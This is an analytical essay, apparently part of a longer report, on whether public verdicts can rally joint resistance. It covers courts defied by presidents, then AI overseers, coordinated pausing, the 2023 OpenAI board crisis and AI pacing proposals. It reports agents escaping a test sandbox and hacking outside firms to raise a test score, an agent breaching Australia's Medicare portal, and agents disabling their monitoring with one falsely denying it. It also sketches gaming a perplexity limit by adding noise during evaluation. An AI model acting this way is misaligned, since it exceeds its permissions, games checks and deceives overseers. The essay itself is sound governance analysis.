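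Answers differ when a question mentions the other party. At the start of 2025, about 12 percent of people in each party supported ignoring court decisions from the opposing side, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* (2025). By early April, about 24 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats did, though the gap may have narrowed slightly afterwards. The lab's *Republican support for ignoring opposing court orders has roughly doubled* puts support as high as 25 to 30 percent among "MAGA Republicans", Trump's most committed supporters.

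About three-quarters of Republicans therefore did not support ignoring the other side's courts even in April. If they had all been willing to act on that view, they would have far exceeded the 20 percent needed in the evenly divided public. But telling a pollster that a president should obey judges requires no sacrifice. Most voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment also recognised undemocratic behaviour, but few abandoned their party over it.

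The issue in dispute also matters. In April 2025 a Republican strategist told NPR (2025) that the administration felt much safer politically on immigration than on tariffs, because Republicans and independents largely supported its immigration policies. It would therefore have risked less by defying a judge over a deportation than over a tariff. The strategist also said that even some Republicans were uneasy about federal attempts to control private universities, since a Democratic president might one day do the same. The same reasoning sustains restraint in Weingast's repeated game.

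Trump's approval ratings on immigration went from strongly positive to negative within a few months, according to an essay in The UnPopulist. The essay cites survey and experimental evidence that coverage of Abrego Garcia's case contributed to the fall. Its author had an interest in showing that lawsuits work, but acknowledges that they were not the only cause. The decline shows that people changed their minds, but not that they were ready to resist together.

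Millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against Trump in June and October 2025. They objected to many of his policies and to what they saw as his abuse of power, so we can infer little from their turnout about the effect of any one ruling. Large crowds of people who already opposed him would also not have supplied the supporters needed in the example. A better sign would have been Republican legislators, officials or business leaders warning that they would stop cooperating if he defied a particular order, as Israeli companies did in 2025.

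### Whether courts are the last barrier

Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard, has called the courts "the last bulwark" of American democracy. Samuel Moyn and Ryan Doerfler, also law professors, think it is foolish to rely on them this way. According to Tsai and Bugaric, who describe both views, pessimists like Moyn and Doerfler point out that courts have often blocked democratic reforms, and that each new lawsuit gives judges another chance to make things worse.

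Richard Fallon questioned the idea that courts are a final safeguard in *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* (2018). Thomas Jefferson and James Madison believed that each branch of government should interpret the constitution for itself, a view called departmentalism. Later presidents sometimes defied judges or credibly threatened to. Fallon concluded that the United States had never had pure judicial supremacy. He argued that courts normally have the last word because they normally keep to subjects and decisions that politicians and the public will accept.

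Fallon illustrated this with two imaginary orders. In one, the Supreme Court tells the president to stop putting Muslims who enter the country through screening that others don't face. In the other, it tells the president to invade Iran. The president refuses both times, saying the court has exceeded its powers. Fallon hoped Congress and the public would side with the court over the screening and with the president over the invasion.

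Most people would probably agree about Iran. But in a divided country, supporters of the screening policy may think the court has no more right to decide who enters the country than to start a war. The president's refusal gives them a theory with a respectable history to rally around. Hadfield and Weingast's model requires one authority to have the final say, and if Fallon is right, American courts have the final say on a question only while most people accept that it is theirs to decide. Fallon did not think a stronger claim of judicial supremacy would help. In a crisis, he wrote, Congress and members of the president's administration would have to decide how to respond, and the public's reaction would probably be crucial.

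Tsai and Bugaric suggest a more modest role for judges, who can clarify what is at stake and give the opposition time to organise. Trump's first administration tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The Supreme Court blocked it because the official reason for the question was "contrived". The government then gave up because it had to start printing the forms, so no one needed to organise mass resistance.

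Buying time can be especially useful if the dispute lasts past the next fair election. Voters don't need to coordinate, and far fewer of them need to change sides than in joint resistance. In the evenly divided public, if 13.1 percent of the ruler's supporters defected, joint resistance would still fall short. If the same people voted for the other party, the ruler's share would fall from 50 to about 43 percent, and he would lose.

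## Attempts to make judgments about AI trigger joint action, 2017 to 2026

When a supreme court rules against a president, people know roughly what obedience would look like. They have less idea what it would look like after a verdict from an AI overseer, a person or body charged with judging whether an AI system or its developer has crossed a limit. The verdict may reach engineers, rival companies and officials who have never agreed on how they would respond. The debate over what could make them act together began with a discussion of fire alarms.

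### Smoke and alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, no one reported it in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough. If each student had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting it, at least one student would have done so in more than 98 percent of groups. Only 10 percent of students reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

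Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, drew on this experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. His explanation is that each student tries to look calm while checking the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

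Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), because people could always dispute what the event meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it looked. Even experts close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. Some leading AI scientists had written that they would believe general AI was near once they could see how to build it with their existing tools, which would leave little time to prepare.

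Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another test, people grew nervous but waited until someone in a vest told them to go. Grace thought alarms often work because they wake people up, or because a school or employer already requires everyone to leave when one rings. Such a rule lets people leave without looking frightened.

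Grace argued that concern usually spreads gradually. In a possible fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and a few accept the embarrassment of speaking up early. Concern about recombinant DNA, for example, started with a few scientists and grew despite opposition from others. Grace admitted that this process might not be good enough for AI, but pointed out that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. This suggests that the lack of a natural alarm for AI is a reason to build one.

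Overcoming embarrassment is easier than solving the problem Weingast's citizens face, because a student who leaves a smoky room is safe whatever the others do. A company that is the only one to stop training a model may lose its customers to rivals, so it needs to know that they will stop too.

### Pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which AI developers would jointly pause certain work when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) explains how it would work. Developers of the most advanced models have them tested for capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers are told and pause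 their own similar models and related publications. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds, and the process repeats whenever another model fails.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what commits the other developers to pause. They also carry different risks under American antitrust law:

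| Version | Why the others pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Significant, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits, and a contract to stop developing models looks much like such a deal. Developers would have a better argument that a court should weigh the benefits against the harm to competition if they used an independent auditor and objective tests. Felstead adds that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit may deter companies. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked regulators which kinds of safety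 coordination the law allows.

The law therefore discourages the promises that would be most useful. In Cason and Mui's experiments, joint resistance was much more common when the person with something to lose promised to take part. Voluntary pausing is legally safer because no developer promises anything, but it also means that no developer knows whether the others will pause.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building general AI before OpenAI does. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But the charter doesn't define such a project or say who would estimate its chances, so a rival could hardly plan around such a vague promise.

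Joint action also faces practical obstacles. Developers would have to agree on which models count as similar, and telling rivals about a dangerous capability also reveals that it is possible. Tests can also fail safe models by mistake. If five developers each tested four safe models a year, and each model had a 5 percent chance of failing, an average of one false alarm a year would stop all five companies. After a few false alarms, they might start to ignore the tests.

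Developers might also prefer to continue even if they knew that everyone else would pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a free-rider problem with two players. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 6 if both pause and 3 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses, so telling them both to pause would not change what either does.

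This could change if a failed test led the developers to believe that continuing is dangerous. Suppose each developer that continues has a probability d of causing an accident that reduces both developers' payoffs by 10 each. Continuing while the other pauses is then worth 8 − 10d, which is less than the 6 from pausing together if d is above 20 percent. If both continue, each gets 3 − 20d on average, while a developer that pauses alone gets −10d, so it would pause alone only if d were above 30 percent.

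If the developers put the danger at between 20 and 30 percent, they are in a stag hunt. At 25 percent, for example, each should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause, and a public verdict could give it that confidence. The figures are invented, but they show that a verdict may have to convince developers of the danger before it can coordinate them. In this example, a verdict can't coordinate developers who put the danger below 20 percent, and developers who put it above 30 percent don't need one.

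### The OpenAI board and its staff

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. On 17 November four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced their verdict that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as the board's chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

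Unlike most courts, the board could legally carry out its own decision, and it removed Altman at once. But it couldn't make employees stay and work for his replacement. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Brockman. By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

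The letter solved the staff's coordination problem. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost a good job without changing anything. But once hundreds of colleagues had signed a letter stating that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, signing was fairly safe. The board had publicly announced that something was wrong, and the employees responded by uniting against it.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the review found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their discretion in removing him, although his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that they had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI had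 commissioned the review and did not publish it in full, so outsiders couldn't check these findings.

That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had withheld information and had several times misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it based on material from another executive, Mira Murati. He thought the firing process had been rushed and said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. According to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*, the New Yorker later revealed secret memos behind the firing.

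The episode is a useful test of the attributes that Hadfield and Weingast thought a ruling needs before people will help enforce it. The announcement was public and came from the body with the final say. But the charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" described no particular act, so employees couldn't judge whether it was serious or predict what the board would condemn next. Altman had no hearing at which to answer, and the directors were both his accusers and his judges. Even employees who cared about safety had little reason to think that defending the decision would protect anything they valued.

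A better process might not have saved the board's decision to remove Altman. Many employees owned shares, and a planned sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, like the group in Weingast's game that would have to give up a bribe. Detailed charges and a fair hearing might have divided the employees, but some would probably have wanted Altman back regardless of what he had told the board.

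### Drawing lines in public

Later campaigns tried to get agreement before a crisis. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human approval. They left governments to choose the lines and decide how to enforce them, so the call showed that many people wanted a limit but didn't settle which one to defend.

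A dispute over military AI produced more specific limits. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They could unite behind Anthropic's refusal because it named two uses an ordinary reader can recognise. But OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, the same temptation a group faces when a ruler offers it a bribe.

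There was ample warning of danger in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. No rule required OpenAI's competitors to pause too.

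A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and by early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

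This looks more like the gradual spread of concern that Grace described than a single alarm. It also made the concern common knowledge inside the industry, because an engineer at one company could now see that senior people at its rivals shared it. But the signatories were a small minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a count, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, of 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed the 2023 letter, which included a threat to leave. The 2026 signatories didn't promise to withhold anything.

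The wording helped attract signatures but made the agreement less precise. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that Yudkowsky founded, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either a few models breaking out of their enclosures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right choice. It probably was for a request to start preparing, but if the signatories later had to decide whether a particular event justified slowing down, they might find they had agreed to different things.

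### Who should do the judging

Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably. But Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a competitor that loses from a slowdown will wonder whether the leader chose the pace to protect its lead, just as a president's supporters may discount a ruling by judges they consider opponents.

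In November 2026 Amodei answered part of this criticism with a plan for legislation. The principles he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

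A waiting period is easier to check than a test for danger because anyone can measure how much time has passed. But people still have to agree on which models are "much stronger" and when the period starts. Outsiders can't see what a company does with a model before releasing it, so the rule would depend on the inspectors that Amodei wants inside the companies.

### What makes a line clear enough

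On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They wanted the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

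Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time, giving the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit might forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number on an agreed set of texts until the safeguards were ready.

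A number like this is harder to argue about than a phrase like "emerging risks". As with a court ruling, everyone who has to act on the verdict must read it the same way. If the number is published and developers have accepted a threshold, they should nearly always agree on whether someone has crossed it.

But reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, can make the model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards more of this training, letting them improve their models while staying within the limit.

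A company could also cheat by submitting a version of its model that mixed each prediction equally with a random guess. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct word, so the perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to about 8. After the test, the company could remove the guesses to restore its original model.

Even honest companies would have to agree on how to calculate the number. Models read text in pieces that may be shorter or longer than a word. If another model split the same passage into two pieces instead of three and gave it the same total probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 rather than 4. Measuring perplexity per character would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a company from cheating or from improving its models in other ways.

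People must therefore be able to tell when somebody has crossed a line, and care enough about it to act. These requirements can conflict. A perplexity threshold is clearer than a ban on "dangerous" models, but crossing it would matter less to people. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, a perfectly clear number may have too little convergence with what people fear. Developers could use a simple number to trigger an independent inspection and let the inspectors decide whether to require a pause, but the inspectors would then need the attributes that OpenAI's board lacked.

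Outside evaluators also depend on information from the people they inspect. A company has good reasons to control its secrets, but if employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator may miss evidence it needs for a verdict. A written rule on this, agreed before any dispute, would protect both the company and its employees better than a judgment afterwards.

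### What binds anyone now

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals binds the industry as a whole. Governments have not agreed on the general set of limits that the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for, and its deadline is weeks away. Coordinated pausing is still only a design. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the American government, and OpenAI's limits on ability would bind other companies only if those companies accepted them. Anthropic is following its own 14-day wait, but a company can usually drop a rule it made for itself.

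Amodei's longer waiting period would need a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may change the chances of passing one. A law would also remove the antitrust problem, since a company that stops because the law requires it hasn't made a deal with its rivals.

The European Union and California already regulate AI developers, but neither requires one company to stop when another company's model fails a test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

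The lawmakers behind three of the strongest American state laws on AI safety said in September that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on AI companies to work together until safety research catches up.

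## Whether a verdict could rally people against a powerful AI developer or system

An overseer who cannot stop an AI developer or system has to rely on people who can, and who those people are depends on whether the company or the system has crossed the limit. A company might keep training a model after an overseer has found it dangerous. Or an AI system might defy the people in charge of it, for example by switching off the software that monitors it against the wishes of the company that built it. Both are rulers whose power people may want to limit, but a company and an AI system depend on others for different things.

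### What people could withhold

| What people withhold | From a company | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Engineers resign or strike | People refuse to do what it cannot do itself |
| Custom | Users and businesses cancel | Businesses stop giving it tasks and accounts |
| Computing power | Chip makers and data centres stop supplying it | Data centres shut down its copies |
| Permission | Governments block training or sales | Operators cancel its passwords and network access |

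OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how powerful a threat to stop work can be, though they used it to oppose the directors' verdict that their chief executive should go. A customer boycott works more slowly, because each customer who leaves takes away only one subscription, while losing a data centre can stop training the same day. An AI system has no subscriptions to lose, so a boycott affects it only by taking away something it uses.

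A company that runs every copy of a disobedient system can turn it off, if it wants to, without coordinating with anyone. Coordination becomes a problem when many firms run copies. Suppose a hundred firms each have one, and the system can spread again from any copy that survives. If each firm independently has a 99 percent chance of shutting its copy down, there is only about a 37 percent chance that all hundred will. The firms could learn from a public verdict which system to stop and when, but each would also have to be almost certain to shut its copy down.

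Permission can come from much smaller bodies than national governments. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that communities should have standing to consent to, contest or refuse the algorithmic systems that govern them. Tenant councils and tribal governments could refuse such systems in their own domains, and local governments could decline federal money that required using them. The proposal concerns public uses of AI, such as allocating welfare, so it would not let a town stop a company from training a model. One town's refusal would also have little effect on a large developer. A verdict could matter more if it gave hundreds of councils a reason to refuse in the same month.

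### When institutions stop needing people

These threats work only while the ruler needs what people can withhold. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could steadily reduce that need, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to keep them running. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out the law and soldiers who will fight, which gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a state without it.

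The closest parallel is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs less from its citizens, so they have less to bargain with, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could put other states in a similar position if machines produced most of their wealth. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If that share fell close to zero, a general strike would halt very little production.

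Even a dictator needs people in the police and the army, and they can refuse orders, as some Ukrainian officers were prepared to do in 2004. If machines took over surveillance and much of the fighting, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. A state might also predict protests and break them up before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards could survive such changes but struggle to control the AI systems that carried out policy. A board could still publish its verdicts, but the state would need little cooperation from the people who read them.

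The same could happen inside a company. Suppose a developer gains 20 by defying its overseers but loses all the work its employees do if they walk out. If that work is worth 60, the developer obeys. Once machines have taken over five-sixths of the work, the developer loses only 10 in a walkout, so it still gains by defying the verdict even if every employee leaves. "Pacing the Frontier" warned that companies might be close to automating their own research. If engineers wait for proof of this before threatening to leave, their threat may have much less effect.

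In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive. People have often organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters' union has gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

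This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up their influence quietly, but weaker evidence that they would keep it, since the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues could both be right if resistance works best early, while companies and states still need the people who resist. But the evidence that would persuade people to resist may come after that period.

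### Weingast's game with less leverage

In Weingast's 1997 game, joint resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that a group whose challenge fails gets 1, the same as if it had challenged alone. The ruler has harmed both groups, so A gets 2 if it acquiesces. A gets 7 if its challenge succeeds. If A thinks B will join with probability *p*, its expected payoff from challenging is 7*ps* + (1 − *ps*), or 1 + 6*ps*, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 1/(6*s*).

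| Chance that joint resistance succeeds | How likely A must think B is to join |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 17% |
| 75% | More than 22% |
| 50% | More than 33% |
| 25% | More than 67% |
| 17% (one in six) | Even certainty is not enough |

A verdict that raises A's estimate of the chance that B will resist from 10 to 30 percent would therefore lead A to resist if joint resistance had a 75 percent chance of success, but not if it had a 50 percent chance. The verdict could be equally clear and public in both cases.

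As the chance *s* that a joint challenge succeeds falls, the ruler stops being deterred before the citizens become unwilling to fight. He gets 6 by leaving both groups alone and 12 by harming both without being overthrown. If he expects both to challenge, his expected payoff from harming them is 12(1 − *s*), which is more than 6 once *s* falls below 1/2. When *s* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the groups may still be willing to fight, but the threat no longer deters him. They would have to fight repeatedly to defend a limit that the threat alone used to protect, and they would usually lose.

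AI could also make divide-and-rule more effective. Weingast's ruler could never offer B more than the 3 he took from A. A company whose system makes its users richer or healthier can offer much more, because most of that benefit isn't taken from anyone else. Suppose the bribe to B rises from 1 to 5. B then gets 13 today by siding with the company and 7 by joining A. Joining A therefore means giving up 6 now in return for 6 in every later round, which is worthwhile only if B's discount factor is above 6/(6 + 6), or 1/2. With a bribe of 1, the threshold was 1/4. A group with a discount factor of 0.4 would turn down the smaller bribe and accept the larger one.

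This calculation assumes that the company will turn on B after B has let A down. If B expects to keep its benefit permanently, it compares 13 in every round with 8 and would not resist, however patient it is. Many people who find an AI system useful and don't expect it to harm them are in roughly this position.

An overseer could try to change users' minds by showing that the same fault threatens them too. It could also demand a repair instead of a ban. Users may lose a system for a week while the company repairs it, but a ban would take it away altogether. Benefits act as a bribe only if users would have to give them up, so users have less reason to oppose a repair.

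### Whether a few firms and governments are enough

Perhaps a verdict could work by rallying a small group of leaders, without the public. A few laboratories build the most capable models, they depend on a small number of chip suppliers, and a handful of governments have power over both. The leaders of all three can follow a technical verdict closely and discuss how to respond. Similarly, in Myerson's model, ten captains who met at court could hold a ruler to his promises.

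Resistance is much easier to coordinate when it needs fewer participants. Suppose joint resistance has a 50 percent chance of success, and a chip supplier should therefore join only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that everyone else it needs will join. If it needs two others, and they decide independently, each must be at least 58 percent likely to join. If it needs nine others, that figure rises to 89 percent. Three companies can also ask one another about their plans, which a million customers can't do.

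These firms and governments may also keep their leverage after most people have lost theirs. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose labour had no economic value. But its author finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies would lose power unless the AI systems had the wrong goals. A chip supplier could still withhold chips if hardly anyone worked.

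However, a small audience will mainly protect itself. A chip supplier has little reason to enforce a verdict about people whom an AI system has wrongly denied welfare. If the developer is one of its largest customers, the supplier may also have more to lose than any ordinary user. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry between states to push them towards relying more on AI, so a government that withheld permission would worry about falling behind.

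Rallying a small audience of firms and governments is therefore more promising when an AI system threatens everyone, including them. If a company harms only outsiders while its suppliers and government profit, the outsiders will still need support from the wider public.

### Divided opinions and late news

Many people are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the finding in its title from an American poll. But people can give that answer because they fear losing their jobs or because they fear losing control of AI, and these two groups might respond to quite different verdicts. The poll also didn't measure what either group would give up to slow AI down.

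In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, the company's staff and American adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. It may therefore be easier to unite engineers and customers behind a verdict on something an AI system has done than behind a warning about what the next one might do.

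Warnings from AI companies can also look self-interested. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term that usually means an industry has shaped the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Someone who distrusts Anthropic may therefore take its warnings either as an admission that its products are dangerous or as an attempt to gain protection from competitors.

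Jedlička expects such divisions to deepen. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI could form what Jedlička calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc, and those who have lost work or autonomy could form a movement against it. The predicted bloc would obstruct collective resistance in the same way as Weingast's bribed group.

Disagreement of this kind can do a lot of damage when people act on one another's reputations. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) model a population in which helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*. Most people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Anyone who refuses a good person, or helps a bad one, gets a bad reputation. The population's only institution can only announce who is good and who is bad.

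Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. If everyone judges privately, people disagree so much about who deserves help that each person looks good to only half the others, whatever she does. Someone who follows the rule earns 1 on average, while someone who never helps earns 1.5, so helping dies out. Now suppose the institution announces a single verdict on each person and is wrong 10 percent of the time. Someone who follows the rule then earns 1.8, while someone who never helps earns 0.54.

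A firm that stops trading with a condemned AI developer similarly needs others to regard its refusal as justified. If half the industry sees the boycott as an attempt to cripple a rival, the firm gains little by taking part. Kessinger and Plotkin assume that everyone accepts the institution's verdict, but people would be less likely to accept it if the institution were accused of regulatory capture. They also consider judges who take bribes and find that regular audits can stop bribery from spreading. Overseers who depended on developers for money would probably need similar checks.

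People must also find out what has happened. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, four or five months earlier. It is also harder for people to rally around 19 separate cases than around one.

One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A government is the kind of small, powerful audience that could withhold permission from a developer. Australia's government couldn't consider doing so over the breach for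 about three months, because nobody had told it what had happened.

In other cases it is hard to tell whether an AI system has defied anyone. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An overseer would have to decide whether the agents had broken a limit or misread an instruction, using evidence from monitoring that the agents had weakened.

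### Whether AI could talk people out of acting

A developer facing a hostile verdict could use AI to argue against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 online conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI changed their views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

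In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. Its messages were about five times as long as the debaters', and it replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants also mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An overseer who publishes a careful two-page verdict might therefore face dozens of quick objections, and few readers would know which were true. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with bad goals could even use persuasion on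 its auditors.

A chatbot was much less persuasive when it argued covertly during everyday use than when it argued openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

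Both experiments showed that AI can change the minds of people who take part in an open debate with it, but most people may never do so outside a study. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over to the real world. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months.

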